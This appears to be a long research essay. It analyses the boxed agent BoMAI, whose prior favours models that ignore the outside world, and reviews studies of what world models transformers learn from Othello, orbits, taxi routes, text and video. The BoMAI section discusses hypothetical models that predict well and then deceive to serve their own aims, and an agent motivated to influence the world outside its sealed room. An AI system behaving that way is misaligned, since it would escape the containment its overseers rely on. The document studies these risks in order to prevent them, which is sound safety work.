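An episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the computer fills the remaining steps with empty replies and rewards of 0 before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

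BoMAI tries to maximise its total reward for the current episode only. It plans with a single model, the most probable one given everything it has observed. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the messages instead. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor, and it becomes rare over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if the true environment is among its candidate models.

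They draw a causal diagram of this set-up. During an episode, BoMAI's messages affect the room, and the room determines the replies and rewards. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return. No causal chain runs from a message, through the outside world, to a reward in the same episode, so changing the outside world can't earn BoMAI any of the reward it is trying to maximise.

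However, BoMAI acts on its model of this situation, which may be wrong. One model could treat the reward as the number that the operator types, and another as the number that the computer's memory will hold next month. These numbers are the same unless someone tampers with the memory, so ordinary experience can't show which model is right (a problem with any reward that an agent receives through a sensor). But an agent that plans with the second model has a reason to influence what the operator does after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee good behavior.

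### An outside world that stands still

The prior has to distinguish these two models because the data can't. The operator's replies on Tuesday may depend on anything that happened on Monday night, so the prior can't simply exclude the outside world. The candidate models must include the true environment, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives. This makes the design impossible to run, and Cohen and colleagues offer it as a theory that might guide practical designs.

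Each candidate model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's messages from one tape and random bits from another, and writes the predicted replies and rewards on a third. It does its calculations on two more tapes, one with ℓ cells of one bit each and one of unlimited length.

| | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Short tape | Available | Available |
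| Unlimited tape | Locked | Available |
| Output of replies and rewards | Allowed | Blocked |

The machine's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Each cell of the short tape therefore adds log2(1/β) bits to the description length, while the unlimited tape adds none. The addition per cell is 1 bit if β is 1/2 and about 10 bits if β is 1/1,000.

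A machine could also use its internal states to store information, such as which step of a calculation it has reached. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) therefore counts a doubling of the number of states as one extra cell. It also divides the weight among all machines with the same number of states, so a machine that needs many states gets very little weight, much as a long program does under the Solomonoff prior.

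Suppose BoMAI and the operator spend an episode discussing a bridge. To predict what the operator types, a machine needs only the room and the operator on its short tape. When the door opens, it can use the unlimited tape to work out what happened outside during the episode and what the operator does before coming back. It then copies the new state of the room and the operator to the short tape. In this model, the outside world doesn't change until the door opens. This doesn't make the machine's predictions less accurate, because nothing outside could affect the room during the episode.

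A machine that predicts next month's memory contents has to output each reward during the episode, but that reward depends on what the operator will do over the coming month because of this conversation. The machine therefore has to simulate that month on the short tape. If this takes 1,000 extra cells and β is 1/2, its prior weight is 2^1,000 times smaller than the other machine's. The two machines make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so the ratio between their weights stays the same.

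The favoured machine can hold the whole outside world on its unlimited tape, so it isn't a local model. The room is isolated only during an episode, and an operator who comes back with news connects BoMAI's observation channel to the outside world. At 40 words a minute, the operator types about 14,000 characters an hour. If a model of the wider world saves a hundredth of a bit per character, the figure assumed earlier for internet text, it saves 250,000 bits after about 220 eight-hour days of typing.

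BoMAI's design limits what it models its rewards as depending on without limiting what it knows. Cohen and colleagues remark that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists even without observing it directly. They also want BoMAI to learn about that world, and they expect that if the operator provides enough relevant data, it will learn how cancer responds to various treatments and propose groundbreaking research.

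### Benign models and the theorem

A Turing machine's calculations aren't labeled as representing the room or the outside world. Cohen and colleagues therefore define what a machine models by comparing its output with real events. A *feature* is any property of the real world with a value between 0 and 1, such as the number the operator last typed. A machine models a feature if, for every sequence of messages that BoMAI could send, the machine's rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's values. A machine is *benign* if it models a feature that doesn't depend on any outside event caused by BoMAI's messages in the same episode.

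The number the operator types meets this condition, even if the operator feels generous because last week's advice worked, since that outside event resulted from an earlier episode. The number in the computer's memory next month does not meet it. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues add that a machine whose rewards match no recognisable feature isn't benign either.

The safety result depends on the *Space Requirements Assumption*: every sufficiently accurate machine that isn't benign needs more space than the true model, which predicts perfectly. Space is the length of the short tape, plus the allowance for internal states in the 2021 version. A machine is sufficiently accurate only if, given how BoMAI actually behaves, the probabilities it assigns to all possible futures differ from the true ones by no more than a small amount ε.

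Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually selects only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof has four steps.

1. Combine all machines that need more space than the true model into one large predictor. Lowering β reduces the combined weight of these machines relative to the true model. Choose β so that the true model starts with more than c times their combined weight.
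2. To overtake the true model, the combined predictor must assign the actual record a probability at least c times as high as the true one. The chance that it keeps doing so forever is at most 1/c, just as a gambler at fair odds has at most one chance in c of multiplying a stake by c. So with probability at least 1 − 1/c, BoMAI eventually stops selecting machines that need more space than the true model.
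3. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, BoMAI also eventually selects only machines that are accurate to within ε.
4. Suppose BoMAI later selects a machine that isn't benign. It must be accurate, so by the assumption it needs more space than the true model. But BoMAI no longer selects such machines, which is a contradiction.

These steps don't depend on what "benign" means and would work for any property, as long as accurate machines without that property needed more memory. The theorem therefore replaces a question about an agent's motives with the question of whether accurate machines that aren't benign need more memory.

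The assumption probably holds for detailed simulations. A simulation has to store the state of whatever it simulates, and a room and a city together have more state than the room alone. Simulating both therefore takes more memory, even though a whole can have a shorter program than one of its parts. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for models that take shortcuts.

### Ten agents from a leaderboard

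Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of a looser claim, that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the September 2019 leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing agents. For each task, they took the neural-network agents that scored above the median, measured each agent's memory by the width of its network's widest hidden layer, and kept the smallest width. They measured the size of the environment by the number of variables in its state, and left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels.

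In the ten remaining tasks, the networks were 8 to 24 units wide for tasks with two to four variables and at least 400 units wide for tasks with 24. But the size of the environment is only part of the explanation, because tasks with the same number of variables had networks of different widths. Two versions of a lunar-landing task with 8 variables had widths of 64 and 128, and two walking tasks with 24 variables had widths of 400 and 1,600.

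This is a very weak test, and Cohen and colleagues say it doesn't settle the matter. The networks had to choose good actions, which doesn't require a model that predicts everything the agent will observe. Programmers chose the widths, and the leaderboard doesn't show whether a narrower network would have done as well. The tasks also take place in separate worlds, whereas the assumption compares a room with the same room plus its surroundings. A better test would compare two environments, one containing everything in the other, but Cohen and colleagues found no existing data of this kind.

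### The objections of 2019

An earlier version of the design penalised computing time during an episode instead of memory. Cohen posted it online as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) and paid prizes for the best comments.

Paul Christiano showed that this penalty would have almost no effect for an extremely long time. The prior didn't count the time needed to produce a machine's description. A short program could therefore calculate the predictions for the first N episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of messages, and build them into the machine as a table. This adds only the few bits needed to specify N. If simulating an episode directly takes 10^15 steps and β is below 0.999, the table avoids a penalty of more than a trillion bits. The prior would favour direct simulation only once N was too large for a program of about a trillion bits to specify. Cohen accepted the point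 and changed the prior. The 2021 version penalises both cells and states, so storing such a table anywhere the machine can read during an episode would incur a large penalty.

Wei Dai's main objection was that if an ordinary computer needs exponential time to simulate quantum physics, a time penalty makes the true model extremely improbable. The most probable model might instead simulate an alien intelligence that has invented fast ways of predicting the operator. The alien could predict accurately for a long time and then give false predictions to serve its own aims.

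Cohen replied that a program that used the alien's methods directly would be faster than one that also simulated the alien. Wei Dai answered that the direct program might be much longer. He compared it to a program that gets a robot from a planet with no technology to another star. The shortest such program is probably a general intelligence with a reason to make the journey, since a program that listed every necessary invention would be far longer.

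Christiano agreed with Wei Dai. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to write down and a fast approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits, but one that simulates a capable scientist needs only about n, because the scientist can find the laws and derive the approximation from them. Cohen argued that a program that does science and never deceives anyone should be shorter still. Christiano asked for an example that would beat every program containing an agent with its own aims. Cohen thought a powerful search method might, but had no specific algorithm in mind, and they didn't resolve the question.

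Penalising memory instead of time weakens the quantum part of this objection. An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of a quantum event by adding up the possible histories one at a time, which takes exponential time but relatively little memory. The rest of the objection still applies. Because the new prior doesn't penalise time at all, a simulated civilisation could do most of its thinking on the unlimited tape between episodes and bring only a compact prediction method into the next one.

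Wei Dai also asked how anyone would choose β. If it is too small, the most probable machine copies random bits to its output, and BoMAI is useless. As β rises, BoMAI becomes more capable, but at some unknown value it may become unsafe, and finding that value by trial and error could be disastrous. Cohen suggested starting with a very small β and raising it from there. Wei Dai replied that a small β only delays the problem, because the penalty applies once while gains in accuracy add up over the episodes. Cohen answered that the penalty only has to outweigh any advantage in program length that a harmful model might have over an equally accurate harmless one. This is correct, and it holds for the memory penalty too, but it applies only to the models that remain in the long run.

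Christiano doubted that a result about the long run captured what Cohen wanted. Even without a special prior, a model can mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times, because it loses probability whenever it predicts worse than the true model. Cohen replied that without that prior, BoMAI would discover a model's errors only by acting on them, whereas his proof excludes harmful models without BoMAI having to act on them. Christiano remained unconvinced that the proof excluded enough harmful models.

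The theorem gives no limit on how long BoMAI takes to settle on benign models. Suppose an accurate model of the operator needs a petabyte of memory, the figure Leuenberger uses for a human brain. If β is 1/2, this adds 8 × 10^15 bits to the model's description length. An operator who types four characters a second, at 7 bits each, provides at most 28 bits of evidence a second. A crude model that needs little memory could therefore remain the most probable one for about nine million years of continuous typing, or longer if β is smaller.

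In the discussion, Cohen suggested that a similar theorem might hold for the best model within any given computing budget, though he called this argument "shady". Cohen and colleagues also expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it has learned enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. Their expectation is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but not for one built on a language model already trained on text about the world.

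Two other commenters on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Joe Collman and David Krueger, questioned whether a model of the room can leave out the future of the outside world. The operator's thoughts about what will happen after the door opens affect the rewards, so a model that predicts the operator well may have to simulate some of that future anyway. It could then use the same simulation to make its rewards depend on outside events. Cohen replied that the operator imagines only a small part of what actually happens, so such a model would still need extra computation. Under the memory penalty, the question is whether it would need extra cells. A slightly inaccurate model might save more cells by simplifying the operator than it uses to simulate the outside world. The Space Requirements Assumption rules this out for a small enough ε, but nobody has proved the assumption.

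## What do sequence models learn from small closed worlds?

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that they could work out the positions of the pieces on an Othello board from the activations (the numbers a model computes to make a prediction) of a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear formula is enough to recover these positions if it labels each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, as Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beliefs in Feedback*.

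Lists of Othello moves are a nearly perfect example of an isolated channel. Researchers who write the program that generates the data know its states and laws exactly, so they can compare what a network has learned with them.

### Belief states inside a transformer

Suppose a machine has a hidden switch with two positions, A and B. At each step it prints 1 with probability 0.8 if the switch is at A and 0.2 if it is at B, and otherwise prints 0. The switch then changes position with probability 0.1. The machine is a *hidden Markov generator*, a process whose current state determines the probabilities of its next output and next state, while an observer sees only the outputs.

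An observer who thinks the switch is equally likely to be at A or B sees the machine print 1. The probability that the switch was at A and the machine printed 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that the switch was at A is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The switch may have moved since then, so the probability that it is at A now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For longer histories, the observer repeats this calculation after each output, starting from the latest belief.

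| Symbols so far | Probability that the switch is at A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The last two histories contain the same symbols but lead to different beliefs, because the more recent symbol is better evidence of where the switch is now.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, write the update for any such generator as

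new belief = ηT / (the sum of the entries of ηT),

where η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T is a table for the symbol that the generator has just printed. The entry in row i and column j of T is the probability that a generator in state i prints that symbol and moves to state j. For the symbol 1, the rows of T are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). The belief (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

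A belief about which of two positions a switch is in can be plotted as a point on a line, with certainty about one position at each end. With three hidden states, beliefs lie in a triangle whose corners are certainty about each state, and the beliefs that different histories lead to can form an intricate fractal. To look for this pattern in a transformer, researchers calculate the correct belief after each of many histories, record the transformer's activations for the same histories, and fit a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. If the map also gives the right beliefs for new histories, the activations contain those beliefs.

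This is less surprising for generators in which the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. The probability that the switch machine prints 1 is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of A, so any network that predicts the next symbol perfectly must contain the belief in some form. Shai and colleagues note that the processes in their experiments have the same one-to-one relation between beliefs and next-symbol probabilities. Their experiments are more informative about how a network arranges its beliefs when the data come from several processes at once.

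### Five processes in one stream

Shai and colleagues ran five independent processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. They encoded each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations as a single *token*, the unit that a transformer reads and predicts. Nothing in the data indicated that token 347, for example, was a combination of five symbols.

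A network could represent its beliefs about these five three-state processes jointly, with a probability for every combination of hidden states. That takes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, of which 242 can vary freely because the total must be 1. It could instead keep a separate belief about each process, with two free numbers each, for a total of 10. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information, just as the probabilities for two unrelated dice are enough to calculate the probability of any pair of throws.

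After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. This network's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation. A network with 480 dimensions gave similar results, which is better evidence because it had enough room. The beliefs about different processes also occupied nearly perpendicular directions, so changing one would hardly disturb the others.

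Shai and colleagues then added noise that made separate beliefs inaccurate. They replaced each token with a random one at a fixed probability. If one part of a token looks very unlikely, the whole token is probably noise, so a good predictor should give less weight to its other parts too. This creates correlations that five separate beliefs can't express. At every noise level, the network still settled on about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. It added dimensions later, as training continued to reward better predictions, and with 20% noise it stayed close to the separate representation throughout.

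### Processes that affect each other

A street and the region around it affect each other, since lorries drive from one into the other. Ehrlich and colleagues study generators that interact in this way, each taking the other's output as its input. They prove that if an observer starts with independent beliefs about two such generators and sees every symbol that passes between them, the beliefs stay independent however strongly the generators affect each other. This is because the symbols contain all of each generator's influence on the other.

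The transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained on these exchanges also kept separate beliefs about the two generators. A linear map recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992 (R² is the share of variation explained, so 1 is a perfect fit). To test whether the network uses these beliefs, they replaced the part of the activations that represents one generator with the values for a different history. The prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the altered belief implied. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the beliefs than the linear map alone, although the method did not work for every pair of generators they tried.

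The number of dimensions saved by keeping separate beliefs about each part, rather than one joint belief, grows quickly with the number of parts. In a version of the game of telephone, each of N generators passes its symbols to the next one in a ring. Separate beliefs take 8N dimensions and a joint belief takes 9^N − 1, so five generators need 40 dimensions or 59,048. For three to five generators, the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in the activations was within one of 8N.

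Hiding part of the exchange removes this advantage. When Ehrlich and colleagues left out one generator's symbols in another pair, a perfect predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation rose from 16 to 27 on average, and increased in all ten comparisons.

These results suggest that if an agent's surroundings are only weakly coupled to the outside world, a network trained on data from both is likely to learn separate models first, because they predict almost as well as a joint model. The network may take a long time to learn what the two have in common, or never learn it if the gain in prediction is too small. If the coupling is strong, whether separate models are enough depends largely on whether the agent observes what crosses the boundary. For example, a network with a camera that records every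 vehicle entering and leaving a street can model the street separately from the region around it. If vehicles also use a side road out of view, beliefs about the street and the region become correlated, and a good predictor has to track them together.

BoMAI's sealed room is closer to the second case, because the operator talks to people between episodes and BoMAI receives only what the operator types. A designer who tried to find and remove the part of the network that models the outside might therefore also damage its model of the operator. This is an extrapolation from generators with a handful of states. Ehrlich and colleagues also say that finding such beliefs in a network is still an unsolved problem when nobody knows the true beliefs in advance.

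### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

A belief state is defined over a list of hidden states and their transition probabilities, and that list may be long and arbitrary. Planetary motion follows a short law, so it is a better test of whether training finds one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets, every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which together spanned 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

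Vafa and colleagues then applied an *inductive bias probe*, which tests how a network generalises from a small amount of data. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move relative to one another. The researchers created 100 small datasets in which the correct answer was a simple function of these quantities, and *fine-tuned* the network on each, training it a little further on the new task. If the network had organised orbits by their physical state, it should have given similar answers for similar states whatever the task. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

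They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found that the network's predictions for one sample of solar systems best fitted cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. For another sample, the best formula was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples gave five different formulas, while a comparison model given the true physical state recovered Newton's law every time.

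Ambiguous data can't explain the network's failure, because the simulated planets had orbits of many sizes and shapes. Data from a single circular orbit would have been ambiguous, as Yuan and Liu (2026) explain in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* A planet on a circular orbit moves in exactly the same way under gravity as under a force that grows in proportion to distance, provided the two forces are equal at that radius. Even an endless recording of the orbit couldn't distinguish the two laws. But a planet released from rest at twice the radius would have an eighth of the acceleration under gravity that it would have under the other force.

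A more serious difficulty is that the comparison model was given the planets' masses, while the transformer had only their positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit, so their positions reveal very little about their masses. Part of the force task may therefore have been impossible for the transformer. However, the direction of the force doesn't depend on mass, and a similar transformer did badly at predicting that too. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions averaged 0.337, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means a right angle.

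Newton's law is a far better model than the transformer when judged by description length. A program that applies the law step by step might take a few thousand bits, plus a few hundred for each system's starting conditions. The transformer's parameters take 1.7 billion bits at two bytes each. Training didn't produce the short program because it rewards accurate prediction regardless of the model's length.

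Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. Their networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the board it produced still had the right legal moves. A perfect predictor would have to distinguish boards with the same legal moves, because they may allow different moves a few turns later, but knowing the current legal moves is nearly enough to predict the next token.

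### Numbers, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa and colleagues' setup made Newton's law hard to find. The first difficulty was that a transformer begins training with no information about which coordinate bins are neighbours, so bin 3,500 is as unrelated to bin 3,501 as to bin 12. After training, the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from the network's representation of its bin had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Distances this distorted make it hard to calculate a force.

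Giving the network ordinary numbers avoids this, but small errors then build up as the network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the positions during training. The best noise level was a standard deviation of 0.1, for orbits whose average radius was between 0.5 and 2. With the added noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size they tried.

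The network still didn't use Newton's law until Liu and colleagues also shortened its *context*, the number of past positions it can look at.

| What they looked for in the activations | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| The force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| The shape and orientation of the orbit | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions the network can work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it, much as Kepler did. With only two, it has to use something close to

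next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The two positions give the first two terms, but the network has to calculate the acceleration, which in this problem is the force divided by a constant. On a circular orbit of radius 1 in their units, leaving out the acceleration would make each prediction wrong by about 0.04.

These experiments show that an ordinary transformer can represent Newton's force, but on an easier task than the original. Every planet orbited the same fixed sun, so the force depended only on position, and all the recordings used the same time step. The researchers also chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs two positions. Most importantly, the networks with longer contexts learned ellipses instead and predicted the orbits more accurately, so someone who cared only about prediction would have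 chosen them.

An ellipse is a good and fairly short model of this data. It would fail in a system where the planets pull noticeably on one another, but the training data contained no such system, so leaving out those pulls did not make the network's predictions on that data less accurate.

Christou and colleagues kept the bins and tried to improve the network in other ways. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum during training, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the average squared error of its generated positions from 1.08 to 0.14, in squared Earth–Sun distances, although the first figure varied greatly between three training runs. In another version, the network recorded positions relative to the sun and learned to predict how its own activations would change from one moment to the next. The average cosine for the direction of the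 force rose from 0.337 to 0.544, but this still corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, and the result comes from a single pretrained network.

### A map of Manhattan

A transformer can look up any earlier token in its context, so it doesn't need to keep a complete summary of the past in its current activations. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training task that requires such a summary. A small second network receives the transformer's final-layer activations and the next token, and predicts the final-layer activations after that token. The two networks train together, and the transformer can then work without the small one.

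If a model perfectly predicts both the next token's probabilities and its own next activations, its activations must be a belief state, meaning that they contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. This is because one could use the current activations alone to calculate the probabilities of the next token, choose a token, calculate the next activations, and repeat until the end of the sequence.

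Teoh and colleagues tested the method on 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. In 2024, Vafa and others had used such routes to show that a transformer could choose legal turns almost every time even though the map implied by its output contained many impossible streets.

| Test | Ordinary training | Next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New journeys with only legal turns | 97.0% | 98.7% |
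| The same, with frequent forced detours | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation for two routes to the same place | 65% | 71% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the activations | 160 | 53 |

In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share of correct solutions rose from 33% to 55%, and to 59% when the network learned to predict eight steps ahead. A transformer trained simply to predict several tokens at once, also looking eight steps ahead, reached 57%, so much of that gain comes from looking further ahead. The method also solved nearly every example of a path-finding task that is very difficult to learn with ordinary training. For a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on standard tests rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and next-token predictions became slightly worse.

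The impossible streets may have been misleading evidence about what the original network had learned. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the 2024 transformer trained on random routes. For 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections, they could detect at least 90% of the time when the taxi was there. They could also recover which intersection a legal turn leads to in 89% of cases. The network had learned the map well but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it, because its representations of thousands of intersections overlap and the signal for the current one weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far away. Artificially strengthening that signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

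A network can therefore contain a better model than its answers suggest, and this might be true of the orbit network. The inductive bias probe measures only what the network does after fine-tuning, so it would miss a correct representation that fine-tuning failed to use. Liu and colleagues found that the network's coordinates were badly distorted, which makes a correct representation of Newton's law less likely but doesn't rule it out.

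The variety of the data mattered more than the training method. Beckmann and colleagues examined a second network of the same size, trained on nearly shortest routes instead of random ones. They could reliably identify only 17% of the intersections from its activations, although it represented the direction of the destination. Drivers who take direct routes rarely approach the same intersection from every side, so predicting their turns requires much less of the map.

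### Good enough for the task

An agent that learns from rewards may need even less of a world model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested agents that contain a learned model of their environment on three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching for a target with a jointed arm. They had each model predict its own internal state after a series of actions, then compared this with the state it inferred from what actually happened. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards even though the predicted and inferred states diverged within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one agent that had learned directly from rewards, leaving it to plan with its model alone, it did much worse on the pendulum and the cart.

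This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers only agents that succeed at a wide range of goals that take many steps, whereas the agents above each had a single task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied a different agent that had learned 30 tasks and found no correlation between the reward it earned on a task and the accuracy of its model on that task.

Training therefore tends to find a model that is good enough for the data and the task, and it may stop well before finding the shortest law that generated the data. The formula for when a universe-scale model becomes shorter than a local one can't predict when a trained network will adopt the universe-scale model. The orbit network was trained on 20 billion tokens, far more than needed to offset the few thousand bits it takes to state Newton's law, and it still relied on rules that changed from one sample of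 solar systems to the next.

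## What do models learn from text and video drawn from the whole world?

Knowing who invented Othello helps to predict the next word in an article about the game, though not the next move when people play it. The names of rivers, the dates of elections and the habits of newspaper editors also make some internet text easier to predict. Even a modest language model trains on so much text that these small savings easily outweigh the extra length of a model of the world. But the orbit network never found Newton's law, even though the law is short, so we can't tell what a network has learned from the size of the possible saving.

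Text also contains information about how the world changes. A model has to predict the result of an action to continue "She dropped the glass on the tiles, and", and infer the action from its result to continue "The glass lay in pieces because". As Zhu points out, predicting the next token can therefore train a model to do both, although nobody designed the task to teach it how the world behaves.

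### Many cameras on one world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a program that predicts what a set of cameras will show. A camera here is any process that turns the state of the world into data. For a language model, something happens, people write about it, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a program collects the pages, filters them and cuts them into tokens. A good predictor has to account for every stage. If the filter discards pages written in capital letters, for example, the probabilities of the next token change even though nothing else in the world has. These stages are the language model's pointer, since they determine where its observations come from and what form they take. They are much messier than the living-room camera's data cable because they involve millions of writers.

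Unlike frames from a camera, documents in a training set don't arrive in chronological order. The date of a text is therefore one of the hidden facts the model has to estimate, perhaps from prices, spellings or the names of politicians.

Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable language model needs to imitate only the person writing, because what people write depends on what is around them. Someone complaining about a late train, for example, is responding to trains, timetables and the weather. But modeling each further piece of the world improves the predictions less, so they expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and distant things only roughly, much like the weather map with small squares around the street camera. They consider this picture plausible but list several alternatives, including that a language model is just a loose collection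 of rules of thumb.

What a model infers from a prompt also depends on what it has already learned. If a model is told that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area and has learned little else about him, it might infer that he went home to his family. If it has learned that he grew up there, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

### Maps in the activations

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models, represents where places are and when things happened. They gave a model the name of a place, recorded the activations at the last token, and fitted a linear formula to predict the place's coordinates from them. They did the same for the dates of historical figures, entertainment and news headlines. The formulas worked well on names and headlines left out of the fitting. They were least accurate for places within New York City,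 where the largest model gave better results than the smaller ones.

Some of this could come from spelling, since a name may contain a state, a borough or a number, and a formula could learn what those imply without the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well a predictor does using only counts of two- to four-character sequences in the name, and then what share of the possible improvement over that predictor the activations provide. For the dates of entertainment, the share is at least three-quarters. For historical figures it is 0.58 with the larger model and 0.46 with the smaller one, and for headlines it is 0.54 and 0.21. The models therefore contain dates that can't be worked out from the spelling, and the larger model contains more of them.

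Later work looked at the shape of these representations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) found curved structures for both time and space in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It used 29,503 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), historical dates lie along an open curve, cyclic time forms a circle, and geographic maps are curved sheets.

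The same shapes appear in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that much simpler programs compute from which words occur near each other. Nearby towns appear in similar texts, so a program can recover something like a map without representing roads, coastlines or anything else about the towns. A map in the activations is therefore weak evidence for a rich model of the Earth. It is better evidence that predicting text well requires learning some geography. A local model that covers only the statistics of a text feed will contain a rough map of the world because the feed does.

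Training aimed at geography can make a model's internal representation of location more precise. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave tuned language models descriptions of places and trained a small network to recover the coordinates from the models' activations. The recovered locations were most precise in the later layers. Because the models were tuned, this result is weaker evidence of what ordinary text prediction produces.

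### A city known only by its distances

Evidence that a model has learned a map is more convincing if the model can use the map to work out something that no document stated. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and a city with a code name. Asked afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In a similar experiment, a model fine-tuned only on the results of individual coin tosses could determine whether the coin was biased. Such inferences were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated hidden structures.

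Identifying the hidden city gives a shorter description of the data after only two distances. A distance of up to 20,000 kilometres, to the nearest kilometre, takes about 14 bits, so two take about 28. Picking one place from a list of a million takes 20 bits, and a model that already has the coordinates of every place can then calculate all the distances. A model without a map would first have to learn one, which would take far more data. Wide training therefore lets a model infer each new hidden fact from little data, so anyone who deletes a fact from a training set also has to look for the scattered documents that imply it.

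### Videos that look right

A network that generates video has been trained on camera footage of an enormous number of things falling, rolling, melting and spilling, so we might expect it to have learned some physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video models on 40 tasks. For each task, each model received a starting picture and a description of an experiment, and made four videos, for a total of 1,280. Software then tracked the objects and measured whether they moved correctly.

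The measurements use ratios wherever possible, so nobody needs to know the picture's scale. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. This ratio is the same for any speed or strength of gravity. A video can score up to 15 points for consistency, meaning that the objects stay recognisable and the required events are visible, and up to 85 for physics. It gets no physics points if its consistency is below 80%.

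The best model averaged 57.76 out of 100 and the worst 18.81. The tasks varied even more.

| Task | Best model's score | Worst model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid in connected vessels | 99.01 | 93.09 |
| Light reflection | 96.15 | 0.00 |
| Free fall from rest | 34.54 | 18.03 |
| Melting ice that contains a stone | 15.00 | 0.00 |

Free fall is the clearest example. Every video passed the consistency check, but the average score was only 26.61. At least 12 of those points must have come from consistency, which leaves fewer than 15 of the possible 85 for the fall itself. The objects kept the same appearance as they fell, but the distance they fell didn't grow with the square of the time.

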